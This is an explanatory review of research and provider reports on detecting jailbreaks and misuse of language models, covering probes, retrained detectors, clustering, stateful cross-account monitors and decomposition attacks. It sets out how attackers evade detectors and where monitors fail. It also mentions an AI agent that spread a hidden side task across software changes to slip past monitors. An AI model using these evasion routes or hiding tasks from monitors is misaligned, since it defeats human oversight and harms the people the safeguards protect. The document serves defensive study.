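Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt fails because one harmful sentence hardly changes the mean across several hundred thousand tokens. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this but can cause false alarms, since a few of so many tokens will score high by chance. The third probe avoids both problems by averaging within short stretches and then taking the highest average. It was about as accurate overall as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts with the most uncertain probe scores gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

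These probes read only the prompt, so they can't detect whether an attack worked. Most also did badly on attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against an attacker who adapts to them.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) look for signs of jailbreaks in each layer of open models, including GPT-J, Llama, Mistral and Mamba. They stacked the activations for many prompts into a three-way table of prompts, token positions and activation values, then broke it down into a small number of recurring patterns. A simple classifier uses the strength of each pattern in a prompt to estimate how strongly each layer reacts to a jailbreak. Skipping the layers that reacted most blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, but it also changed the model's behaviour on 6% of harmless prompts, which a provider could hardly accept.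 The test used a version of the model without its safety training, which made the effect easier to isolate but the test less realistic.

Good results on familiar data may also come from shallow cues. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) cite earlier work in which probes scored above 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions. One way to expose this is to train a detector on every dataset except one and test it on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with 105,000 samples in 17 datasets. David and Fomin report that detectors lost 8 to 16 points of AUC in earlier tests of this type. AUC is the percentage chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt.

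David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, recovered part of such a loss by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify it. They read the activations at the end of the instruction, then removed the instruction before the model answered. This raised the average AUC on left-out datasets by up to 4 points, and on two datasets it raised the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B from about 80 to 90. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The gain was small for a Qwen model that already scored well. The researchers do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

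An attacker with a copy of the detector can search for a jailbreak without leaving a trace. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, point out that many detectors are public and always give the same verdict on the same text. The attacker can therefore test prompts privately until one works and the detector doesn't flag it, and the provider sees only that final prompt. Attackers who did this evaded each conventional detector in the study at least 79% of the time, when the detectors had a false positive rate of 1%.

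Aremu and colleagues made the detector harder to copy by fine-tuning the model so that its activations line up with a secret random direction whenever it gives a harmful answer. An attacker who doesn't know the direction has to practise against a detector that uses a different one. This cut the evasion rate by more than half. But the method still missed 34% to 68% of harmful answers from four families of attacks that had not adapted to it.

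### Unusual prompts and new jailbreaks

A provider whose detectors mostly recognise what they have seen before could instead look for anything that differs from normal traffic, but most of the unusual prompts it found would be harmless. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, which are full of weapons and damage figures. The Gemini probe that scored prompts by their highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, even though they contained only ordinary code and questions. Strange languages, pasted log files and experimental poetry could also cause false alarms.

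An effective exploit can also look ordinary. The attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories read like fiction, and the probes in the table missed between 38% and 48% of them. A search for unusual prompts probably would not have caught more of them, because people often use these models to write stories.

A new jailbreak is easier to recognise by its effect than by its wording. Piet and colleagues developed one detector that recognises the wording of jailbreaks and learns from new examples every week, and another that tests what an exploit does.

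### Detectors that go out of date

JailbreaksOverTime contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from the voting website JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues found 76 different exploits in archived copies of the site and drew ten for each day. They weighted half of the draws by an exploit's total votes, to imitate novices who take whatever is popular, and the other half by how fast its votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trend. The remaining 900 jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

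Most of the exploits came without a payload. The researchers gave each one a different harmful request, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising them. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot, in which the researchers found and relabelled another 54 jailbreaks.

They then trained a detector, a version of the small model Llama 3.2 3B, on human labels for the first month. Without further training, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Over the whole period, it caught an average of 95.8% of jailbreaks (plus or minus two points) at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

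The researchers remedied this by retraining the detector every week on its own labels. The current version labels the week's new prompts as jailbreaks or benign, and the prompts go into the training data as if those labels were correct. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as with correct human labels every week. It would miss 3 jailbreaks in a thousand, compared with 42 for the original version.

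The method can work if jailbreaks change slowly, although it sounds circular. If a new prompt keeps most of an old exploit and adds a new paragraph, the detector still recognises the old part and labels the prompt correctly. Retraining on that prompt then teaches the detector to recognise the new paragraph, so it can detect a later prompt that keeps the new paragraph but drops the old part.

Wrong labels can build up in the same way. When the self-trained detector started with only one week of human labels, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.0% without retraining. Retraining only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about also left it below its original level. An entirely new exploit is a worse problem, because the detector may label it benign and then learn from that label. If many people use the exploit over the following weeks, each retraining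 could make the detector more confident that the exploit is harmless.

### Testing what an exploit does

Piet and colleagues call their method for unfamiliar exploits active monitoring. It needs no training and has four steps:

1. Keep only the conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer, according to OpenAI's moderation service. This removes most ordinary traffic and also most failed attempts.
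2. Separate the exploit from the payload. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the prompt with a gap where the harmful request was. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. Put ten other harmful requests into the gap, one after the other, and send the results to a test model, Mistral 7B. Each request asks for a different type of harm, and the researchers chose requests that the model normally refuses.
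4. Count the types of harm in the ten answers. If there are at least five, the method reports a jailbreak.

The method counts types of harm because the number of harmful answers can be misleading. For example, someone may write a long violent story that gets the model to continue it. If the method inserts a request about fraud, the model may just continue the violent story. Ten tries then give ten harmful answers but only one type of harm, so the prompt does not count as a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would produce whichever type of harm was requested. If the exploit doesn't work at all, the model refuses and the count stays near zero.

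At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the detection rate, but this is the miss rate.) The weekly retrained detector caught 99.8% of all attempts at the same false positive rate, so it was the better choice for familiar exploits. Some false alarms came from harmful requests that Mistral answered without any jailbreak, and others came from innocent texts with words such as "wound" or "abuse".

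The result was different for attacks that neither active monitoring nor the retrained detector had seen. Piet and colleagues generated these attacks with AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that search for text that makes a model comply. They combined each of 32 AutoDAN and 24 GCG exploits with 50 harmful requests, and about three quarters of the resulting prompts produced a harmful answer. Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring failed mostly at its second step, because GPT-4o-mini had trouble finding the exploit when part of the prompt was gibberish.

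The two detectors therefore work well together. Active monitoring found three quarters of the harmful jailbreaks that the retrained detector had missed. When the researchers used it to recheck everything the retrained detector had passed, the detection rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. The gain was small because the retrained detector already missed few jailbreaks in the 2023 data. Piet and colleagues suggest that human analysts could review what active monitoring finds and add confirmed jailbreaks to the training data. One correctly labeled example of a new exploit would also help with the problem of wrong labels.

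These results are good evidence that testing an exploit's effect can reveal jailbreaks that look new, but weaker evidence of how many a provider would find today. The researchers simulated the popularity of most of the jailbreaks from website votes, tested only single prompts rather than attacks over several turns, and assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. Precision would also be much lower in real traffic. Mistral 7B was fairly easy to jailbreak even in 2023, and an exploit for a much stronger model may not work on it. A provider would have to run the third step on the model it wants to protect, which costs more.

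Catastrophic jailbreaks would require further changes to the method. The first step depends on recognising a harmful answer, and a service that looks for violence or self-harm may not flag a dry technical passage about a pathogen. The provider can't rely on its own real-time classifier as the filter either, because an exploit that got past it once would get past it again. Piet and colleagues decided against using their retrained detector as the filter for the same reason. A slower and more capable model could do the filtering offline.

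The final count is also unsuitable for an exploit that works on every question about chemical weapons and on nothing else, because it would produce only one type of harm, well short of five. A provider could instead insert ten different questions about chemical weapons, but it would have to check that each answer addressed the new question. Otherwise it could again mistake ten continuations of the same answer for ten successes.

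### Patterns that nobody searched for

Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, groups conversations without a list of what to look for, whereas every method so far looks for something specific, even if only a harmful answer. A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. A language model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and description. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

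Clio is cheap enough to run regularly, since analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test shows that Clio can reconstruct the main topics in a body of conversations, but it provides little evidence of how well Clio finds rare abuse.

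Clio normally discards groups with few accounts or conversations to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the system's output, gives the example of a cut-off that discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations. Such a cut-off would remove an exploit that five people had just begun to share. Anthropic therefore turns off the cut-off for safety investigations and lets a few authorised employees trace the groups back to accounts.

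In one investigation, Clio found many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play out of Claude. Anthropic's staff reviewed them, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and banned them. This is the closest published example to an exploit spreading from user to user. Clio compares meanings, so it also caught some abuse that a search for identical text would have missed. But explicit role-play is far from catastrophic, and the group was already large when Clio found it.

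Grouping by task may also separate people who share an exploit. The five accounts in the earlier example used the same wording around five different requests, so a summary of what each user wanted would put them in five groups. A provider looking for exploits should instead ask the model to summarise how the user framed the request, for example as a story, a translation or a puzzle. Clio can group conversations by any aspect that a model can describe, but Tamkin and colleagues do not report testing it on new exploits.

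The system can also find weaknesses in classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed where the classifiers had probably made mistakes. For instance, they often missed translations of explicit content, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A provider might find a successful exploit in a group with high ratings and few flags. However, the rating model can also make mistakes, and Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

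Clio's biggest weakness for early warning is that it needs misuse to be repeated. Tamkin and colleagues state that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, so it can't be relied on to catch a lone attacker's first success. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes another Anthropic system, which can examine one user in depth. The company used it to monitor an October 2024 feature that let Claude operate a computer. A single click on a website may be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers, and nobody can tell which from the click alone.

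The system condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, from which a model writes a report on the user's overall activity. The report assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions, so a human reviewer can check the evidence without reading everything. The instructions include a list of known harms but also cover anything else that looks clearly harmful. This allowed the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not on the list.

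Human reviewers rated 96% of the interaction summaries as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall activity harder to evaluate, so reviewers checked them against the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst behaviour they found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The system can therefore detect unexpected misuse, but Sumers and colleagues do not report any catastrophic jailbreak for it to find. In February 2025, Anthropic was extending the system to cyberattacks and weapons.

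Summaries can also omit the evidence. If an attacker disguises his request as fiction, the summary may describe a user who is writing a novel. An attacker could also write text to mislead the summarising model, which is why Anthropic keeps that model's instructions secret. But a disguise has to work across the whole account. The man with forty failed attempts would probably be easy to spot, because the report would show the refusals he received next to his eventual success. The five people who copied his prompt would be much harder to find this way, because they have no failures on record.

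## Linking conversations and accounts into a campaign

In the invented example, the man's forty failed attempts and the five later uses of his prompt belong to the same campaign. His attempts all had the same payload but each tried a different exploit, while the later uses had the same exploit but different payloads. An attacker can also use decomposition instead of an exploit, splitting the payload across requests that may have no wording in common.

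| | Searching | Copying | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | One actor | Many people, often strangers | One actor, often with several accounts |
| What stays the same | The payload | The exploit | Only the purpose |
| Refusals and blocks | Many before the first success | Few or none | Few |
| What the provider has to compare | A user's requests with his earlier ones | Wording or framing across accounts | What the answers add up to |

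A detector built for one of these patterns can easily miss the others. A count of refusals catches the man but not the five people who copied his prompt. A detector that compares wording across accounts would find those five, but it would miss an intruder who used one account to map a computer network and another to test passwords, because the two requests share little wording and system administrators send both every day.

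One actor can also search for a working technique and then use it on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that was using Claude without permission and sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic hides this reasoning partly so that competitors can't train their own models on it. Most of the requests failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger operation. The tests gave Anthropic a chance to act before that operation started, but the company doesn't say whether it noticed them in time.

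### Where stateful monitoring began

Stateful monitoring comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A tiny change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker who sees only the labels has to find the right change by trial and error, so he sends thousands of almost identical pictures. The attack can be detected from the sequence of pictures, though not from any single one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) therefore proposes a detector that keeps a record of what each user has sent.

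The detector converts every picture into a list of 256 numbers. It uses a neural network *E*, which the researchers trained to give similar lists to pictures that look alike, even after a rotation or a change in brightness. For each new picture *x*, the detector finds the *k* most similar pictures in the user's history and calculates the average distance to them:

*d*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ᵢ)‖.

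If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the provider closes the account. The researchers used *k* = 50 and chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time. One needed about 325,000 pictures on average and set off 6,377 alarms, while the other needed about 14,700 and set off 288. Both rates are about one alarm for every 51 pictures, the highest possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its memory after each alarm. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a rival method, criticises this design because most of an attacker's pictures pass without an alarm, so someone with several accounts can continue the attack.

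Chen and colleagues expected the attacker to open new accounts, and they measured their protection by how many he would need. He would need at least 200 to get a single picture wrongly labelled. Attackers who disguised their pictures to look less alike still set off at least a hundred alarms on average. The protection depends on the price of an account, which the researchers assumed would involve something like a valid credit card or phone number. A well-funded attacker can afford many of those. One operation in Anthropic's 2026 report used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak.

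A detector for jailbreak searches would also have to react sooner. With *k* = 50, the man in the example would have succeeded ten requests before the first possible alarm. A lower *k* would catch him but also flag more innocent users who reword blocked requests. No setting helps against a search on a private copy.

### Tasks split into harmless parts

In January 2025, an attacker set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. According to press reports quoted in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025), he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A sport shooter might ask any of these questions, so it would be hard for the provider to recognize an attacker from any one of them. This is true even if he wasn't trying to hide anything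 and just wanted the answers, which is possible.

The researchers wanted to measure how much an attacker gains by deliberately splitting a task. In their attack, a weak model without safeguards breaks a dangerous question into smaller ones, a strong model with safeguards answers these, and the weak model combines the answers. Existing tests were unsuitable because weak models could do many of the tasks alone, and on one leading set of questions Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% without refusing, so an attacker had no reason to split them.

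*Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* produces harder questions by having GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security to be more dangerous. It keeps only the questions that a safety-trained Claude model refuses, that weak models usually get wrong, and whose answers several strong models agree on. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions met these criteria. Because the method uses agreement between models as a proxy for correctness, some of the official answers may be wrong.

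The table gives the share of the 50 biology questions that the attacker got right.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best of four ordinary jailbreak methods | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting tasks made the biggest difference for GPT-5, which was the hardest to jailbreak by other means. For both Claude models, the best ordinary jailbreak worked about as well as splitting. The questions are multiple choice, so some successes are lucky guesses, and answering exam questions is much easier than making a weapon. But if providers get better at stopping ordinary jailbreaks, attackers will have more reason to split their tasks.

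Splitting a request doesn't work on every model. *Magnet* (2026) compares requests sent in one message, over several turns and in separate sessions, and finds that splitting gave attackers no meaningful advantage against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 in its two scenarios. But even failed attacks met fewer refusals when spread over separate sessions. This makes early warning harder, because a failed attack that meets no refusals leaves much less for the provider to notice.

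Brown and colleagues also tested how well a provider could detect the parts. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on them, barely better than chance, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the AUC to 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on the jailbreak prompts. The test was much harder than telling the dangerous parts from unrelated prompts, such as requests for recipes, because the harmless prompts were parts of other biology and security questions that models are willing to answer.

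The researchers then tried to detect harmful users rather than harmful prompts. Their detector keeps the 30 most suspicious prompts from a user's history, however old they are, because a detector that read only recent requests could be evaded by sending harmless ones until the suspicious ones dropped out of view. With this list, Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, reached an AUC of 0.86, up from 0.71 on single prompts. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the list seems to help most when a capable model reads it. Attackers who mixed in many harmless requests could still increase the number of false alarms.

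Giving a monitor more history isn't enough by itself. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which an AI agent hid a side task by spreading it over several proposed software changes. Monitors that received more of the history still missed the side task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

### Monitoring across accounts

Keeping a list for each user fails if the attacker gives each part of the task to a different account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack and a monitor to catch it. In the attack, one model receives a hacking task and hands out small pieces of it, described as ordinary engineering work, to other agents that never see the whole. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises on its own, but between 37% and 40% when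 it gave the pieces to GPT-5.2 agents. A standard monitor caught this attack a fifth as often as earlier attacks, including one that split the task within a single conversation.

Their stateful monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. **Score the request.** A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Represent it.** The monitor computes an embedding, *e*, of the same text.
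3. **Compare it with earlier requests.** Earlier requests from all accounts are already in groups, and each group has a centre *c*, roughly the average of its members. The monitor finds the group with the largest *e* · *c*. If even that value is too low, the request starts a new group.
4. **Add up the suspicion.** Each group keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the *k* highest scores and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. It also requires that *k* requests each reach a minimum score, so one very suspicious request can't carry the group.
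5. **Examine the group.** If the group passes both tests, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether they belong to one attack. It also does this when a single request scores high but not quite high enough for a refusal.

Suppose the provider refuses single requests that score above 0.8, and examines a group when its five highest scores add up to more than 2.5. Five accounts send related requests that score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. None of them would lead to a refusal, but the total is 2.6, so a model now reads all five together. (These numbers are invented.)

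Comparing each request with the centre of each group of conversations takes far less time than comparing it with every stored conversation. In the tests, about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, so the monitor could run while users waited for an answer. Regrouping all conversations for every new request, with a method like Clio's, would be too slow to block requests in real time.

In simulated traffic, the monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one, so an attack that the standard monitor stops after 20 steps would end after about 14. The researchers hid their attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, and the advantage shrank when the harmless traffic became very large. A big provider has far more traffic than that, and new groups of innocent programmers would constantly be doing similar work. The harmful traffic also came from the researchers'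 own attack, and attacks that divide the work differently might be harder to group.

The researchers also had people spend two months trying to defeat the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks as well, because the attackers had reused variants of the same prompt on several accounts. This may be the paper's most useful result for early warning, because a provider can see that five accounts are using the same exploit without knowing whether they belong to one person.

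### Linking accounts by more than their text

Payment data, network addresses and timing can link accounts whose requests have nothing in common. A customer used one account to write a grant application for poxvirus research, and Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxy servers shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. In another investigation, two operations aligned with Chinese security agencies used the same exit point of a commercial VPN. Habits can also link accounts. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, but his program always asked for a batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions.

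These links can group unrelated users together or miss people who are working together. The account behind the poxvirus application looked like one user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, so adding up their suspicion scores would have given a total that described none of them. Anthropic attributes another pool of accounts mainly to the Chinese company Alibaba, but the pool also carried traffic from two of Alibaba's competitors. The people behind an Iranian opposition campaign shared no account infrastructure, and Anthropic connected them through other evidence, including a common set of instructions.

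It is safer to treat a shared address or payment method as a reason to compare accounts more closely than as proof that one person controls them. An address may belong to a university with thousands of students. The evidence is much stronger if two accounts share a rare payment method, started in the same hour and ask for complementary parts of a dangerous task. A provider could account for this by lowering the monitor's threshold for groups whose accounts have several independent links.

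### Accounts with no visible link

An attacker may leave no such links. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in that case, a monitor using only the provider's records can't distinguish the attacker from unrelated users who leave identical records. For example, three new accounts may ask for A, B and C, which are harmless separately but dangerous together. The accounts may belong to one attacker who combines the answers on his own computer, or to three strangers who never meet. A better classifier can't tell which, because the difference lies in what happens to the answers afterwards.

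The provider still has some protection if the attacker gets only one attempt and ordinary users behave differently from him. For example, if nearly everyone who legitimately asks for A has had an account for years, the provider can be suspicious of new accounts. If many legitimate users are new too, it can't refuse the attacker without also refusing them. Even when ordinary users do behave differently, this protection fails if the attacker can try again, because he learns from each refusal which requests and accounts get through.

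The researchers tested this with 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly. They divided these into 365 parts and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. None of the ten monitors could stop the attacks while refusing at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On types of task new to the monitors, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second. In another test, an attacker who learned from refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who always used the same approach.

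A provider might accept more refusals than this for the most dangerous subjects. The overall share of harmless requests that it refuses is

β = π × *M* + (1 − π) × *B*,

where π is the share of harmless requests that ask for one of the dangerous parts, *M* is the share of these that the provider refuses, and *B* is the share of all other harmless requests that it refuses. If one request in 10,000 asks for such a part, refusing every one of them adds only 0.01 percentage points to β. The cost falls entirely on the few specialists who need those answers, and the provider can give them access after checking who they are. Anthropic has taken a similar approach with biology on Claude Fable 5, where it restricts a wide range of questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. This would be much harder for cyberattacks, because millions of programmers ask for the same parts as an intruder.

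The limit matters less for copied exploits, because the repeated wording itself links the accounts. Users can weaken this link by rewording the prompt, as long as the new version still works.

### What published cases show

Real operations have used both splitting and large pools of accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, run largely through its programming tool, Claude Code. According to a 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues, the attackers targeted thirty victims around the world. A separate program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like routine security work, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. The paper's summary mentions deception about the purpose of the tasks but no new exploit. It omits the first signal, how long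 the attackers had been active, how many break-ins succeeded and how Anthropic responded.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows six of them.

| Operation | First signal | Known duration | Reach | How it dealt with the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus research through a reseller's platform | A biology classifier blocked a request | Not stated | Dozens of researchers used the platform | Blocked at first; later texts stressed that the virus lost functions |
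| Break-ins by a French-speaking activist | Not stated | A month | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | Not stated |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | "Internal investigations" | Not stated | One rocket test, which apparently failed | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions |
| Spying software in Iran | Not stated | Not stated | Number of victims not stated | Split the work into innocent web-development jobs |
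| Fake dating apps | Not stated | Two weeks observed | At least 25,000 people | Instructions looked like ordinary role-play |
| Copying of Claude's reasoning, attributed to Alibaba | Not stated | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | A fixed instruction that drew out the reasoning |

The virus case is the clearest example of a single alarm leading to a larger discovery. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, along with every exchange connected to the request. Anthropic investigated further because the application described the research as civilian, although the work was to be done at a military institute. The investigation uncovered a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts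 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic is much vaguer about how it found most of the others. It often credits "internal investigations" or "internal detections", which could mean anything from an automatic alarm to an analyst's hunch. It found two influence operations through outside tips, one from a group that investigates Russian propaganda and one from OpenAI. These two cases are weak evidence that monitoring works, since Anthropic's own systems may have missed the activity before the tips arrived.

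The Iranian case shows how splitting up a task can defeat a safeguard that works well on direct requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into pieces and continued in later, smaller sessions. He used free accounts registered under 16 organisations, each with a single user. In the dating-app case, each exchange was a flirtatious conversation with an invented character. The fraud was clear only from the apps around these conversations, which told customers they were talking to real people.

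Even when an operation lasts for weeks, the provider may have little time to protect victims. For a month, the activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which mixed his traffic with theirs. Criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, but in one break-in they went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. Detecting such a campaign after a week could protect later victims but still be too late for the first.

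Most of the cases involve deception, splitting up the work or persistence rather than a new jailbreak. One Chinese user got Claude to name ten people for police "control" by rephrasing a request it had refused. An operator of fake accounts in Malaysia negotiated milder wording whenever Claude objected. The closest thing to a new exploit was a technique for recovering Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic found both Moonshot and DeepSeek using. Anthropic doesn't say whether one company learned it from the other. Recovering the reasoning helps a competitor train a model and isn't itself a catastrophic jailbreak, but Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained this way can help with biological or cyber attacks.

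The biology cases come closest to catastrophic harm, but they don't document a catastrophic jailbreak either. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this work. Two projects on toxins went ahead largely without interference because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and these projects concerned new compounds with possible medical uses. In such cases, a provider would need to judge the user and the institution as well as the text.

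Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI threat report that describes similar behaviour. Fraudulent job applicants used a chatbot for each step of the hiring process, including cover letters and interview questions. Every request would have been normal for an honest applicant, and Brown and colleagues point out that the provider had to look at many sequences of requests to recognise the scheme.

None of these reports can provide a detection rate, because companies choose which cases to publish and can't report campaigns that nobody noticed. Anthropic describes its own cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical. It also says that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which may reflect stronger safeguards, better-hidden attacks or both. The closest thing to a systematic count is a search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile state institutions,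 which found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic can't count the projects whose links to those institutions it missed.

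## Rarity, false alarms and the time to an alarm

The share of a provider's alarms that are real depends on how rare jailbreaks are, as well as on how good its detector is. Suppose a provider handles 50 million conversations a day and 500 of them contain a working jailbreak. (Both numbers are invented.) Its detector performs as well as the weekly retrained one that Piet and colleagues tested, with a detection rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags about 499 of the 500 jailbreaks and about 50,000 harmless conversations, so only about 1% of the flagged conversations contain a real jailbreak.

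The general formula is

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*),

where *b* is the base rate (the share of all conversations that contain a jailbreak), *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate. Here *b* is 1 in 100,000. A perfect detection rate would add only one or two real jailbreaks a day. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would leave 5,000 false flags and raise the precision to 9%. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate itself.

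Axelsson (1999) analysed this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two attempted break-ins. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags only 70% of the intrusion records at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. But if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, at most about 2% of its alarms are real, whatever its detection rate. Axelsson assumed these traffic figures, but the conclusion holds for any rare event. He doubted that even detectors built around known attacks could wrongly flag as few as 1 in 100,000 harmless records while catching at least half of the intrusions.

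He also believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all of them, even with time to check each one. Burglar alarms have a similar weakness in the daytime, when staff set them off by accident and guards get used to it.

A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 is also hard to measure. Piet and colleagues used 19,650 harmless prompts, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 20 false positives, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 to less than one. A provider can test on millions of live conversations, but then it doesn't know which flags are false. The total number of flags still sets an upper limit on the number of false ones. Cunningham and colleagues' probe design would have refused 0.05% of live queries, so its false positive rate there can't have been much above 0.05%. At that rate, 50 million queries a day would still produce 25,000 refusals.

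### Adding a second check

A provider can run a slower detector on only the flagged conversations. Active monitoring, the method that tests what an exploit does, caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would keep about 478 of the 499 real jailbreaks and 500 of the 50,000 false flags. Precision would rise from 1% to 49%, and reviewers would have fewer than 1,000 conversations to read a day.

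Two detectors' errors are rarely independent, because whatever misleads one often misleads the other. For example, a crime novelist's question about poison contains a harmful subject and an unusual story, and either could cause a false alarm in both detectors. The harmful jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed were also harder than usual for active monitoring, which caught only 75% of them, well below its overall rate.

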